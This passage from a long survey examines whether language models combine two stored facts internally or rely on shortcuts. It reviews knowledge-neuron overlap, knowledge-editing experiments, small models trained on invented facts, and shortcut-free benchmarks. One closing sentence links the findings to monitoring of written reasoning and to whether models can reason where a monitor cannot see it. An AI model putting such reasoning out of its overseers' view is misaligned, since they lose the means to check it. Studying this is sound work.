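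The differences are in the direction Ju and colleagues expected, but they are tiny. Overlap was about half a percentage point lower for frequent pairs when the model answered directly, and written reasoning raised it by 0.2 to 0.6 points. When the researchers lowered the score a neuron needed to count as important, written reasoning no longer raised the overlap for rare pairs (3.01% with it, 3.09% without).

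According to Ju and colleagues, the single-fact questions involved about ten times as many neurons as the full question. Even if every neuron for the full question also mattered for the single facts, the overlap could reach only about 10%. The percentage could therefore change with the number of neurons in either set, even if the model reached the answer by the same route, so an overlap of 3% does not mean that the model used shortcuts 97% of the time.

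Another problem with the comparison to written reasoning is that the researchers measured the neurons at the final answer, after the model had written out its steps. In their example prompts, those steps already state the answer, as in "The spouse of Joe Biden is Jill Biden." The model could copy the answer from its own text, so a higher overlap at that point is weak evidence about how it would have combined the facts without writing out the steps.

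Researchers also disagree about whether knowledge neurons store facts. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) used the same method on grammar and found a neuron in BERT for singular words ("this", "that") and another for plural ones ("these", "those"). Suppressing the plural neuron also made "scattered" less likely, which is not a plural word but often comes before plural nouns. They conclude that MLPs store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge, and that these patterns can reflect mere co-occurrence.

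In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) studied the last layer of GPT-2 Small and found many of the same supposed knowledge neurons for nearly every fact. Switching off the top 20 raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 8 percentage points. Balogh argues that these neurons adjust signals from elsewhere in the network rather than store facts. But the study covered only one layer of one very small model, and facts may be stored in earlier layers.

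Ju and colleagues acknowledge Niu and colleagues' criticism but say they want to compare how the model reaches its decisions, not find where it stores each fact. The method could be useful for that even if "knowledge neuron" is a bad name. Low overlap would still be ambiguous, because a model could recall a fact from one set of neurons when answering the single question and from another when composing. *Cracking Factual Knowledge* (2024), which defends the method, cites evidence that separate sets of neurons can store the same fact.

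### Editing a fact to test the route

Knowledge editing, which changes a stored fact without retraining the whole model, is a more direct test. Ju and colleagues use the question "Which continent will host the next Olympic Games?" Their model has learned that the host country is Japan, so it answers "Asia". A researcher then edits the model to name France as the host. As in the earlier example of moving the capital of Texas, only the compositional route should give the new answer, "Europe".

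The researchers ran this kind of test on GPT-J and LLaMA-2 7B with three editing methods. ROME changes one MLP layer, MEMIT changes several, and MEND uses a second network to calculate changes to the last few layers. After each edit, they asked the full question in three wordings. They counted a shortcut failure when the model answered every single-fact question correctly, including those about edited facts, but still gave the old answer to the full question.

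Editing mostly failed. Depending on the model and method, only 9% to 23% of questions received the new answer in at least one of the three wordings. Ju and colleagues attribute about 20% of the failures to shortcuts. Their figures, which range from 15% to 24%, are shares of all edited questions, but nearly all questions failed in at least one wording, so the share among failed questions is similar, at 15% to 25%. Questions that still received the old answer in all three wordings also tended to have higher co-occurrence counts.

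The researchers then tried to remove the shortcuts for frequent pairs. They found the neurons that mattered for the full question in all three wordings and set them to zero. The table shows the share of questions with at least one shortcut failure.

| Model and editing method | All questions | Frequent pairs, before erasing | Frequent pairs, after erasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEND | 19.0% | 25.8% | 25.4% |
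| GPT-J, ROME | 14.6% | 18.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 19.2% | 25.9% | 22.1% |
| LLaMA-2 7B, MEND | 21.0% | 31.1% | 21.5% |
| LLaMA-2 7B, ROME | 24.1% | 32.1% | 25.4% |
| LLaMA-2 7B, MEMIT | 21.6% | 29.3% | 22.1% |

Erasing reduced shortcut failures by 7 to 10 percentage points in LLaMA-2 but by less than 4 in GPT-J. But the share of questions the models answered correctly at least once rose by no more than 2.7 points, and in LLaMA-2 with MEND it fell by 1.2. The models therefore seem to have given a different wrong answer to many of the questions where they stopped giving the old one.

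This experiment doesn't show how the model reached the old answer, either. The scoring method selects neurons that raise that answer's probability, so switching them off should lower it no matter how the model got there.

Frequent pairs had more shortcut failures than the full set, but they also had more successful edits. With ROME, for example, the success rate in LLaMA-2 was 17.7% for frequent pairs and 12.2% overall. If shortcuts were the only difference, edits to frequent pairs should have succeeded less often. Frequent pairs probably also involve better-known entities, whose facts the model can combine more easily.

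### Why an edit can fail without a shortcut

A model that composes the two facts can still give the old answer if the edit misses the place where it looks up one of them. ROME, for instance, replaces a weight matrix W in one MLP layer with:

Ŵ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Here k is the vector that W receives when the model processes the entity's name, v is the output that would make the model state the new fact, and C summarizes typical inputs to the layer. Multiplying Ŵ by k gives exactly v, while inputs unlike k produce almost the same output as before. The edit therefore works only if the layer's input represents the right entity in a form similar to k.

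A two-hop question can break this condition. *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model edited to name Hartford as the capital of Spain. The model gives the new answer when asked for Spain's capital, but still says "Madrid" when asked for the capital of the country where Picasso held citizenship. The second question does not name Spain, so the model may recall Spain only after the edited layer. If deeper layers still hold the old fact, the model can go from Picasso to Spain to Madrid without any shortcut.

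Zhang and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-J. At the last word of two-hop questions, the logit lens signal for the bridge entity peaked in layers 15 to 17, and the signal for the answer peaked in layers 21 to 24. Weakening the bridge entity's signal in layers 17 to 19 made the correct answer less likely, while weakening an unrelated word's signal had no clear effect. For single-fact questions, the model relied mainly on shallower MLPs at the entity's name. A model may therefore use different neurons for the same fact when it composes, which also undermines the overlap measure.

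They then edited the shallow layers and asked the model questions that depended on the new fact. The model answered 64% of the questions correctly when the edit changed the first hop, but only 3% when it changed the second. The two groups contained different questions, but a change to either fact wouldn't affect a shortcut, so shortcuts alone can't easily explain such a large gap.

For questions in which the edited fact came last, extending the edits to deeper layers raised the share of new answers from 7% to 33% and lowered the share of old answers from 42% to 24%. The deeper edits used two-hop prompts, which might have helped by themselves, but editing only shallow layers with the same kind of prompts brought no improvement.

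He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, also edited GPT-J and varied the layer of the edit. Moving the edit from layer 5 to layer 20 lowered two-hop accuracy from 28.3% to 3.3% for first-hop edits, but raised it from 3.9% to 10.0% for second-hop edits. After edits at layer 20, the model also gave the new fact in only about 30% of cases when a single-fact question was worded differently from the edit. *CaKE* (2025) similarly reports that ROME, which edits early layers, does worse on second-hop facts, while WISE, which makes its changes in later layers, does worse on first-hop facts.

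These results weaken the 20% estimate. Ju and colleagues applied ROME at layer 5 in GPT-J and layer 6 in LLaMA-2, and MEMIT only in layers 3 to 7, so some of their shortcut failures may have come from old facts left in deeper layers. The link between failures and co-occurrence is some evidence that other failures were real shortcuts, although a model might hold more copies of facts about famous entities. The estimate may not apply to current models, because Liu and colleagues found that direct recall had more influence in weaker models and on harder questions.

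An edit can also change what a model says without giving it a fact it can use elsewhere. Niu and colleagues used ROME to change the capital of Canada to Rome in GPT-2 XL. The edited model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". Shi describes a similar problem with fine-tuning, which teaches a model to say the new fact as an answer, while the second hop needs it in the form of an entity. When Shi wrote new facts in that form, models combined them more often than they combined facts they already knew.

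Even a successful edit can be misleading. He et al. raised accuracy on second-hop edits from 3.9% to 39.8% by writing the new fact into six layers. But accuracy on the first-hop fact, which they had not edited, fell from 75% to 50%, and the edited models tended to repeat the new answer whatever the question. The new answer in a second-hop edit is also the correct answer to the full two-hop question, so the models may have answered some questions correctly by repeating it rather than by composing the two facts.

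The Olympics example avoids this problem because it changes the first hop. A model that only repeated the edited fact would answer "France". If it answers "Europe", it has probably used the new host country to find the continent. A changed answer after a first-hop edit is therefore stronger evidence for the compositional route than an unchanged answer is for a shortcut.

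## What kinds of training teach a model to compose

Researchers can rarely say why a commercial model composes some facts and not others, because they don't know exactly what its training text contained. Some therefore train small models from scratch on invented facts, choosing which facts appear in the training text and which appear combined. If such a model then answers a new two-hop question, it can't be because the head and answer often appeared together on the web.

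The key test uses two facts that the model has learned but that appeared in none of its two-hop training examples. For instance, a model might learn that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, and also train on thousands of two-hop questions about other places. If it has learned composition as a general skill, it should correctly name the capital of the state containing Dallas.

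Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, ran this test on an eight-layer model built like GPT-2. They created 2,000 entities and gave each 20 random links to other entities, for a total of 40,000 single facts. The model trained on all of these facts and on two-hop examples with the form "Barack, wife, born in", where the bridge entity is Michelle and the answer is 1964. The researchers built the two-hop examples from 95% of the single facts, called combined facts here. The other 5%, the isolated facts, appeared in training only on their own.

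### From memorizing to composing

The model passed 99% accuracy on its training examples after about 14,000 training steps. Until then, its accuracy on new two-hop questions about combined facts had never exceeded 9.2%. Wang and colleagues kept training for about 50 times as long, and accuracy on these questions rose to almost 100%. Researchers call this kind of late improvement grokking. On questions about isolated facts, the model did not improve even after 2 million steps.

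The researchers found that by the end of training, the layers up to layer 5 retrieved Michelle at "wife", and the layers above used Michelle and "born in" to retrieve 1964. The logit lens showed the bridge entity at "wife" long before the model could answer new questions, but at that stage, changing the hidden state there had little effect on the answer. The effect grew as accuracy rose. This suggests that early in training, the model recalled the bridge entity without using it. It probably answered its training examples by a shortcut, going straight from the head entity and the two relations to a memorized answer.

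Wang and colleagues argue that a model that already gets its training examples right still switches from memorizing to composing because composing takes less storage. Memorizing everything means storing the 40,000 single facts and about 274,000 two-hop examples, while composing requires at most two copies of each single fact, or 80,000 in total. Training also included weight decay, which keeps shrinking the model's parameters and so favors the solution that needs less storage.

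If this explanation is right, more weight decay should make the change happen earlier, and it did. More two-hop examples per single fact should also help, because they give the model more to memorize. With 18 two-hop examples per combined fact instead of 7.2, the model reached 96.7% on new questions before it had finished learning the training examples. Adding more entities while keeping the ratio fixed did not have this effect. Larger models needed fewer steps but showed the same pattern, including the failure on isolated facts.

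### Why the second hop needs its own copy of a fact

Wang and colleagues trace that failure to where the model stores each fact. The lower layers are enough to answer a single-fact question, so training doesn't lead the model to store an isolated fact anywhere else. But in a two-hop question, the bridge entity becomes available only at layer 5, after the layers that hold the second fact. The upper layers therefore need their own copy of that fact, and they acquire one only if the fact serves as the second hop in some training example.

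Conversely, a fact stored only in the upper layers could supply the answer, but it would come too late to supply the bridge entity. A standard transformer therefore needs two copies of any fact it might use in either hop. This fits the editing experiments on GPT-J, in which edits to shallow layers mostly failed for second-hop facts.

Two other results support the storage explanation. Wang and colleagues trained a model whose first four layers shared their parameters with its last four, so that one copy of a fact could serve both hops. This model learned to answer questions about isolated facts, though much more slowly than questions about combined ones. They also trained standard models to compare two entities, for example by age. A comparison needs two facts but no bridge entity, so a model can look up both at the same time in the lower layers. These models learned to compare entities using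 isolated facts too.

### Which hop fails

In Wang and colleagues' hardest test, both facts were isolated, so the result could not show which hop caused the failure. *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of data but also included questions that paired an isolated fact with a combined one. The model eventually learned to answer questions in which only the first fact was isolated, but never those in which the second was.

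In the earlier example, a model that has just learned that Muleshoe is in Texas should be able to name the capital of Muleshoe's state if its two-hop training examples have used the capital of Texas as a second hop. But if Texas moved its capital to Houston and the model learned this only as a single fact, it could not use the new capital in two-hop questions.

Ye and colleagues checked this by choosing some facts and removing every two-hop example that used them as the second hop. The facts could still appear on their own or as the first hop. The model failed on new questions that needed them as the second hop, but its other answers were unaffected. A model trained only on two-hop examples, without the single facts, still learned to answer new combinations, but it took longer.

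The difference arises partly because a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. After "Muleshoe, state", the hidden state is the same whether the question ends there or goes on to ask for the capital, so learning the single fact trains the first hop directly. Single-fact questions don't train the second hop directly, because a single-fact question about Texas contains the word "Texas", whereas in a two-hop question the model has to work from a hidden state it produced itself.

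For the second hop to work, the model's hidden states for a bridge entity have to be consistent across head entities. Ye and colleagues compared these hidden states for the same bridge entity reached from different head entities. Early in training, the vectors pointed in different directions. Later they clustered, first for combined facts and then for isolated ones, and accuracy on the corresponding questions rose at about the same time. Isolated facts joined the clusters only when they were a small minority. With 20% isolated facts, the model could use them as first hops, but with 50% or 70% it could not.

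The same experiments confirm that a model may not use a bridge entity that can be read from its hidden states. Before the model could answer any new two-hop questions, the logit lens already recovered the bridge entity from 92% of the relevant hidden states for combined facts. When Ye and colleagues copied such a hidden state into another question at that stage, the answer almost never changed to match the copied state.

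In another experiment, they trained the model on two-hop examples without separately training it on the single facts that those examples combine. At first the model could state some of these facts, which suggests that it represented the bridge entity in a form it could also output as a word. It then lost this ability while its two-hop accuracy kept rising, so a model can apparently use a bridge entity that a readout would not detect.

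### Two explanations and two remedies

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* repeats the four-way test and finds the same pattern. It also provides better evidence that the hidden state represents the bridge entity itself. The researchers replaced the hidden state for a bridge entity in a two-hop question with one produced from a different head entity that leads to the same bridge. As training went on, the model kept its correct answer after the swap more often, eventually even when the replacement came from an isolated fact. A memorized combination can't easily explain that result, because no two-hop example had linked the new head entity to the answer.

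The paper explains the second-hop failure slightly differently from Wang and colleagues. When the model answers a single-fact question, the lower layers find the answer by layer 5, so the upper layers learn only to turn it into an output word. They never learn to look up the capital of Texas from a hidden state for Texas. To test this, the researchers tried to predict the final hidden state from the one at layer 5 using a single matrix multiplication. This worked almost perfectly for single-fact questions but much less well for two-hop questions, where the upper layers still had to find the answer.

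That result fits both explanations, since upper layers that contain no copy of a fact would also do little except pass the answer along. In either case, training the upper layers to use the isolated facts should help. The researchers did this by feeding hidden states for an entity and a relation directly into those layers, without any two-hop examples. Accuracy improved substantially on the questions the model had failed.

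Their other remedy was a looped model, which runs its hidden states through the same layers twice. The table compares it with the standard model.

| First-hop fact | Second-hop fact | Standard model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | Combined | Succeeds after long training | 100% |
| Isolated | Combined | Improves later | 97% |
| Combined | Isolated | Near chance | 97% |
| Isolated | Isolated | Near chance | 84% |

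On sentences about real entities from Wikidata, a looped model scored 79% when only the second fact was isolated and 66% when both were.

### Changing the training data instead

Venuto and Venuto kept the standard architecture and changed the position of the facts. In a two-hop question such as "Dallas, state, capital", the model finds the bridge entity, Texas, at the second position and reads the second relation, "capital", at the third. In the single fact "Texas, capital", both come one position earlier. The researchers therefore showed the model every fact a second time with a meaningless placeholder in front, which moved "Texas" and "capital" to the positions they have in the two-hop question.

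With this change, the model eventually answered every test question about isolated facts correctly. It failed if only the isolated facts appeared in the new format, and it did not learn to compose without two-hop examples. The format therefore seems to help the model extend a skill it learns from combined facts. These results come from a dataset with 200 entities. With 2,000 entities, the model learned much more slowly, and its accuracy was still below 100% when training ended.

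*Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model, training on both single hops is not enough for two-hop answers, but adding examples in which an entity maps to itself ("Texas is Texas") makes them possible. These examples make the model's vectors for the head entity (Dallas) and the bridge entity (Texas) similar, so what it has learned about Texas also applies to Dallas.

This might not be composition in the sense used here. A model that treats Dallas as a near-copy of Texas could answer "Austin" without recalling Texas first, which would be a shortcut that doesn't depend on co-occurrence. Venuto and Venuto tried similar examples in their own setup, without any two-hop training, and got zero accuracy on two-hop questions. The method may work only when there are few relations to learn.

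The same difficulty appears in ordinary sentences. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) invented 100,000 people, each with details such as a birthday, a university, a friend and an enemy. They trained GPT-2 models on biographies of all these people, but included two-hop statements about only some of them. They then fine-tuned the models to answer questions and tested them on people whose two-hop questions they had left out of the fine-tuning.

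The best mix of training formats gave 76% accuracy on two-hop questions about people who had appeared in two-hop statements. On questions about other people, accuracy stayed at 1% to 2% in every format, even though the model trained on the best mix answered 82% of single-fact questions about them correctly. The 76% may include some shortcuts, because a two-hop statement from earlier training could have linked a person to the answer. Karmim and colleagues suspect that their models learned associations for particular people instead of a general method.

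The wording of the two-hop statements also affected accuracy. Statements that named the bridge entity, much like a stated chain, did not teach the models to do the steps latently when used alone, and two-hop accuracy stayed at 2%. Statements in ordinary sentences that left out the bridge entity raised accuracy to 54%.

### Training on every word

Wang et al. and Ye et al. trained their models to predict only the final answer. Ordinary language models learn to predict every token, which could interfere with composition. In "Ann's mother's birthplace is Lima", the model needs to recall who Ann's mother is after reading "Ann's mother's", but at that point ordinary training rewards it for predicting "birthplace".

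In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) compared the two kinds of training. They created two separate groups of 500 entities and trained models on all 10,000 single facts about them. The training set also included 10,000 two-hop sentences, all about the first group. The test questions were about the second group, whose entities never appeared in a two-hop sentence during training. A standard transformer, a simple looped model and an earlier design called DiscoLoop each answered at most 1.2% of these questions correctly with either kind of training.

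This seems to contradict the earlier experiments, in which looped models succeeded. But those models saw many more two-hop examples per single fact (12.6 in Wang and colleagues' case), and Zhang and Chen suggest that a simple looped model needs that many.

They therefore built a family of looped models called Baton. After the first pass through the layers, a Baton model turns its guess at the bridge entity back into the kind of vector it uses for words in its input:

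φ(h) = Σ q(v | h) W_v

Here h is a hidden state, q(v | h) is the probability the model gives to token v, and W_v is the input vector for that token. If the model is nearly certain that Ann's mother is Maria, the sum is almost exactly the vector for "Maria". The second pass can then use this sum much as if the question had named Maria.

The table shows average accuracy on the test questions for the three versions of Baton, at its peak and at the end of training.

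| Version | Answer only, peak | Answer only, end | Every token, peak | Every token, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baton-H | 100% | at least 96% | 0% | 0% |
| Baton-Q | 85% | 29% | 69% | 12% |
| Baton-Q₀ | 99% | 99% | 78% | 49% |

Baton-H fails under ordinary training because the hidden state that has to supply the bridge entity is also trained to predict the next relation. When Zhang and Chen removed that prediction from training, accuracy peaked at 93% instead of 0%, although it later fell to 6%. The other versions compute the bridge entity in a separate stream that does not have to predict the next word.

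Baton-Q has a different weakness. In single-fact sentences, it can copy an answer it found during the first pass, so it gets less practice at the look-up the second hop needs. Blocking this copying raised its accuracy after answer-only training from 29% to 80%.

How the bridge entity is represented also matters. In one test, Zhang and Chen passed Baton-Q₀'s hidden state to the second pass without turning it back into a word vector. The model still identified the correct bridge entity for at least 99.9% of the questions, but it answered no more than 3% correctly. This is strong evidence that a model can complete the first hop and still be unable to use the result.

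The decline in Baton-Q₀'s accuracy is harder to explain. Late in training, the model could still recall every individual fact in the second group and usually found the right bridge entity. Giving it the correct bridge entity raised accuracy by at most 18 percentage points, so most of the loss came from the second hop. Some of the loss came from chance variation in which word followed a given phrase. Replacing those words with their average frequencies raised peak accuracy from 78% to 93%, but accuracy still declined afterwards.

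The researchers then replaced those frequencies with ones that treated all entities alike, but the decline remained. With these targets, they prevented it by not training the model to predict the words before the answer in two-hop sentences, which kept final accuracy at 99% to 100%. They don't know how predicting those words damages the second hop. A model may therefore lose the ability to compose certain facts as training continues, even though it still knows them.

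### When the facts are in the prompt

A two-hop question can also supply its facts, as in "Ben was born in 1987. Ann was born in the same year as Ben. When was Ann born?" The model then needs to find the relevant sentences and follow the link between them, which relies mainly on attention. It doesn't need to have stored either fact in the right layers. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, trained a three-layer transformer on such a task and found that it performed almost as well when they skipped all the MLPs, the parts thought to store most facts.

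Models do not learn this skill automatically either. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models with up to 8 billion parameters on 1 to 2 trillion tokens of text. Each model was then given the birth years of three people, three statements that someone else was born in the same year as one of them, and a question whose answer was one of the three years. Most of the models scored close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. The 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50%, but most of this advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements.

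Guo and colleagues saw something similar in Llama and Qwen models, which could follow one chain of facts but guessed among the possible answers when the prompt contained a second chain. Their three-layer transformer also guessed at first, then suddenly learned to follow the correct chain after about 800 training steps. A few steps of fine-tuning fixed the problem in a larger model. Allen-Zhu recommends including simple two-hop examples early in pretraining. The models in both studies are far weaker than the latest ones, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

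### What carries over to large models

The experiments on small models show that a transformer can learn to compose, but that knowing both facts is not enough for it to do so. They also suggest that larger models are likely to be weak at composing with facts that the training text rarely uses as a second hop.

They can't show how often that happens. Pretraining text mentions the capital of Texas in many kinds of sentences, including some that describe Texas without naming it, and this could be enough for a model to store the fact in both early and late layers. Facts about obscure places may not appear in such varied sentences. Ye and colleagues argue that their mix, with about seven two-hop examples per combined fact, is a plausible imitation of real text, but they did not measure real text. Karmim and colleagues leave open whether related facts that merely appear near each other could have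 the same effect as two-hop statements.

The invented worlds are also unusually simple. Most use a single sentence pattern and randomly chosen links, whereas real facts come in many wordings and follow regularities that a model can use. Model size could also matter. When Ye and colleagues repeated their experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model went through the same stages, but its accuracy on questions with an isolated first fact fluctuated widely. They describe their findings as preliminary guidance on large models, not a full explanation. Fine-tuning large pretrained models on invented facts is a closer test, because those models have already been trained on a lot of ordinary text.

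## Tests built so that shortcuts cannot help

A model's answer of "Austin" to the Dallas question is weak evidence of composition, because so much text mentions Dallas and Austin together. Researchers have therefore looked for two-hop questions that a model could hardly get right by a shortcut. Some search training text and remove every question whose head and answer appear together. Others teach a model invented facts, which no earlier text can have linked. The newest approach uses real facts that almost nobody would think to combine, such as a scientist's age at death and the chemical element with that atomic number.

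### Filtering real facts

In November 2024, Yang and colleagues released SOCRATES ("shortcut-free latent reasoning"), a set of 7,232 two-hop questions, and tested 41 models on it. Their example of a question to avoid is which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge entity is 1984 and the answer is the United States. But Johansson is American, and the United States is a good guess for any question about Olympic hosts, so a model could answer correctly without knowing when she was born.

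The researchers chose facts from Wikidata and dropped questions in which a second well-known fact links the head to the answer, as Johansson's nationality does. They also dropped questions in which the head entity's name makes the bridge entity obvious. For example, it is easy to guess that the University of Washington is in the United States. To find these questions, they asked GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to guess the country from the name alone, and discarded the question if either model was right. Neither model guessed that the International Graduate School of English is in South Korea, so they kept it. About 100,000 questions remained.

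The researchers then applied a co-occurrence filter, removing every question where any name for the head entity appeared in even one document with any name for the answer entity. Companies rarely publish their training text, so the researchers searched six public collections instead, with about 4.8 billion different documents in total. The filter left about 32,000 questions. Most had a year as the bridge entity, so the researchers kept only some of those.

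They also required the two entities in each single fact to appear together at least once in Dolma, one of the six collections. Otherwise a model might fail a question because it never had a chance to learn one of the facts.

### Catching guesses

The co-occurrence filter does not remove shortcuts from the relation, so Yang and colleagues adopted Biran and colleagues' check for guessing. They gave each model two ablated prompts, which are versions of the question with some information missing. One asks for the host in the year "the person" was born, and the other asks for the host "in the year", without mentioning anyone. If a model answered both the full question and either ablated prompt correctly, the researchers counted the question as guessable and left it out of that model's score.

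They also leave out answers that don't test latent reasoning. Chat models were prompted to fill in a blank without explaining, but some still named India before giving the title of its national anthem. Others listed several anthems, like the options in a multiple-choice question.

The score is called latent composability:

latent composability = C / K

K is the number of questions for which the model gets both single facts right, excluding guessable and unusable questions. C is the number of those questions that it answers correctly without writing out the bridge entity. Suppose a model knows both facts for 100 questions and answers 20 of those two-hop questions correctly, but 8 of the 20 are guessable. Its latent composability, C / K, is (20 − 8) / (100 − 8), or 13%. Without the exclusions it would be 20%, which is 100% minus the compositionality gap.

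The rule for guessable questions can only lower the score, because it removes only correct answers. Some of these may be real compositions. For example, if a model's default guess for an Olympic host is the United States, it gets no credit for working out that the United States hosted in 1984. SOCRATES scores are therefore conservative estimates, at least with respect to guessing.

### Countries and years

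The best models of 2024 did badly overall but very well on one kind of question.

| Model | All questions | Country as bridge entity | Year as bridge entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.4% | 82.6% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o | 7.6% | 84.5% | 5.7% |

The overall scores are low mainly because 6,975 of the 7,232 questions, about 96%, have a year as the bridge entity. Only 166 have a country. If the two kinds had been equally common, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have scored about 45%. The imbalance is a side effect of the filter, which removed most country questions because a person's birthplace and facts about that country often appear in the same document. Yang and colleagues advise against relying on a single average.

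The researchers speculate that countries may be easier because training text more often combines facts about them, for example by mentioning the anthem of someone's home country without naming the country. That would fit the results from small models trained on invented facts. Some evidence also suggests that the first hop fails more often when the bridge entity is a year. Using Patchscopes on Mistral 7B, the researchers could decode the bridge entity more often for countries than for years, even though they looked only at questions for which the model knew both facts.

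With written reasoning, GPT-4o scored 92.8%, and the difference between countries and years was much smaller. Models almost never got a question wrong with written steps after answering it correctly without them. Telling Claude 3.5 Sonnet to think step by step "only internally" did not help, and it scored 6.1%. The benefit seems to come from writing down the bridge entity. When Claude failed despite written reasoning, it had written the wrong bridge entity in 96% of cases.

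Larger models had only a small advantage on latent questions. Yang and colleagues compared pairs of models on questions for which both models could supply the two facts needed. GPT-4o scored 6.7 percentage points higher than GPT-4o mini, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 2.4 points higher than Gemini 1.5 Flash.

### How much the filtering matters

To see how much shortcuts raise scores, the researchers built a second dataset with almost the same mix of question types but without the filters. They also stopped excluding guesses and answers that named the bridge entity. Every model did better, and scores were about three times higher on average. Because the mix of question types was almost the same, the difference can't come from having more questions about countries. The researchers relaxed all the rules at once, so the comparison does not show how much each rule contributes.

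They also searched Dolma for the pairs in Compositional Celebrities, the dataset Press and colleagues used to measure the compositionality gap. For 85% of the questions, the celebrity and the answer appeared together in at least one document. The share was 100% for questions about the capital of the celebrity's birth country and 21% for questions about the country's name in Urdu.

The 85% is the share of questions for which a shortcut is possible, but a model could have used one on far fewer. The figure was also 100% for questions about the birth country's latitude, rounded to a whole number. A number such as 38 appears in many long documents for unrelated reasons, so a model is unlikely to learn a celebrity's link to a latitude from them. Bridge type also makes the two datasets hard to compare. GPT-3's gap of about 40% corresponds to a composability of about 60%, far above the SOCRATES averages,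 but 14 of Press's 17 question types have a country as the bridge entity.

### What the filter can miss

The 4.8 billion documents only approximate each model's training data, so Yang and colleagues checked the country questions again with Google Search, which they say covers about 400 billion documents. They removed any question whose head and answer appeared together there. For the five models with at least 30 questions left, latent composability fell by an average of only 3% of its previous value. If co-occurrences missed by the first check explained the high country scores, the drop should have been much larger.

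Both searches could miss a shortcut that doesn't depend on co-occurrence. Just as a model might treat Dallas as a near-copy of Texas, it might represent a university in Seoul much as it represents South Korea, because the university's name appears near Korean people, streets and companies. The shared features could then make the model likely to answer with the South Korean anthem.

The concern is greatest for country questions, which have the highest scores. Of these 166 questions, 138 are about where a university is, and 123 ask for a national anthem. A general sense that a university is Korean might be enough to pick the right anthem. Getting from a person to the winner of a particular year's Nobel Prize would be harder, because a vague sense of the 1930s doesn't identify one winner. The correct answers to year questions may therefore include a larger share of real compositions. There are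 also more of them than the low percentages suggest, since at most 137 of the 434 questions Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered correctly were country questions.

### Following one model through training

For one model, OLMo 7B, Yang and colleagues could use the actual training text instead of a substitute. The Allen Institute for AI, which developed this open model, published every sequence it trained on, in order, along with 557 snapshots taken during training. The researchers could therefore select questions whose head and answer never appeared in the same sequence, and check when the model learned to answer them.

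For 110 questions, OLMo could recall both single facts at some point but could never guess the answer. It answered 13 of them (12%) correctly in at least one snapshot. For 12 of those 13, it began answering the two-hop question correctly only after it could recall both single facts. Composition requires that order, while a direct link from head to answer could form before the model can recall either fact.

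The result is direct evidence that ordinary pretraining can teach a model to answer such questions without co-occurrence, but it rests on only 13 questions. OLMo had hundreds of chances to get each question right, so a few of the 13 may be luck, although the researchers threw out any question that the model could guess in any snapshot. If a model learns most single facts early, the two-hop answer will usually come later whether the model combines those facts or uses a shortcut.

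### Inventing the facts

Balesni and colleagues avoided having to search training text by inventing 693 chains of facts about fictional people. Each chain consists of a marriage and a birthplace. In one, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o on these facts, with each question and answer in 30 wordings.

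For 450 of the chains, the training data included the two single facts and the two-hop question, with and without written reasoning, to teach the models how to combine facts. For the other 243, the models saw only the single facts. The test was to answer two-hop questions about this second group, such as where Russ's spouse was born.

All four models learned the single facts and did well on the new two-hop questions when they could write out their reasoning. Without written reasoning, their accuracy was no better than chance, and the two open models gave the correct city about the same probability as an answer taken at random from another question.

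Balesni and colleagues tried two remedies on Llama 3 8B. First, they trained the marriages into layers 0 to 12 and the birthplaces into layers 12 to 24, so that the model could use them in the right order. Second, they rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity at layer 10, at the last word of its description. Neither remedy worked. If order were the only problem, accuracy should have been around 50% even without a remedy, because facts scattered at random over the layers would be in the right order about half the time.

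Small transformers trained from scratch also failed when the second fact had appeared only on its own, as the birthplaces in the test chains did. The fine-tuned models also had much less practice with two-hop questions. Their 450 training chains provided about one such question for every two single facts, compared with 7 or more per fact in Wang and colleagues' experiments. The layer-by-layer training put the birthplaces in later layers, but it used questions that named Hay, which may not have prepared those layers for questions that said "Russ's spouse" instead.

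Models did answer two-hop questions when the two invented facts had appeared in the same fine-tuning document. This is weaker evidence of composition than it seems, because the model could have learned a direct link between the first and last names in the document. For example, a document that says Russ married Hay and Hay was born in Showing also mentions Russ and Showing together. The models also succeeded when both facts were in the prompt, but then they did not have to recall either one.

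Models succeeded most clearly when combining an invented fact with a real one. In an example from Balesni and colleagues, a model learns from fine-tuning that Kevin's favorite programming language is Python. When asked who created Kevin's favorite language, it often correctly answers Guido van Rossum, Python's creator, although no text linked him to this Kevin. The researchers conclude that models are "undeniably capable of latent two-hop reasoning".

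In this example, the new fact is the first hop and the old one is the second. This was also the easier arrangement for small models. Pretraining text refers to Python in many indirect ways, so it may provide the practice that fine-tuning on birthplaces did not.

Models can combine facts they learned separately, as the success with one invented fact shows. The failure with two invented facts shows only that this kind of fine-tuning does not make new facts usable in both hops. Someone who saw only the failure might wrongly conclude that models always need to write out two-step reasoning, which would be good news for people who monitor that reasoning if it were true.

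### Combining unrelated real facts

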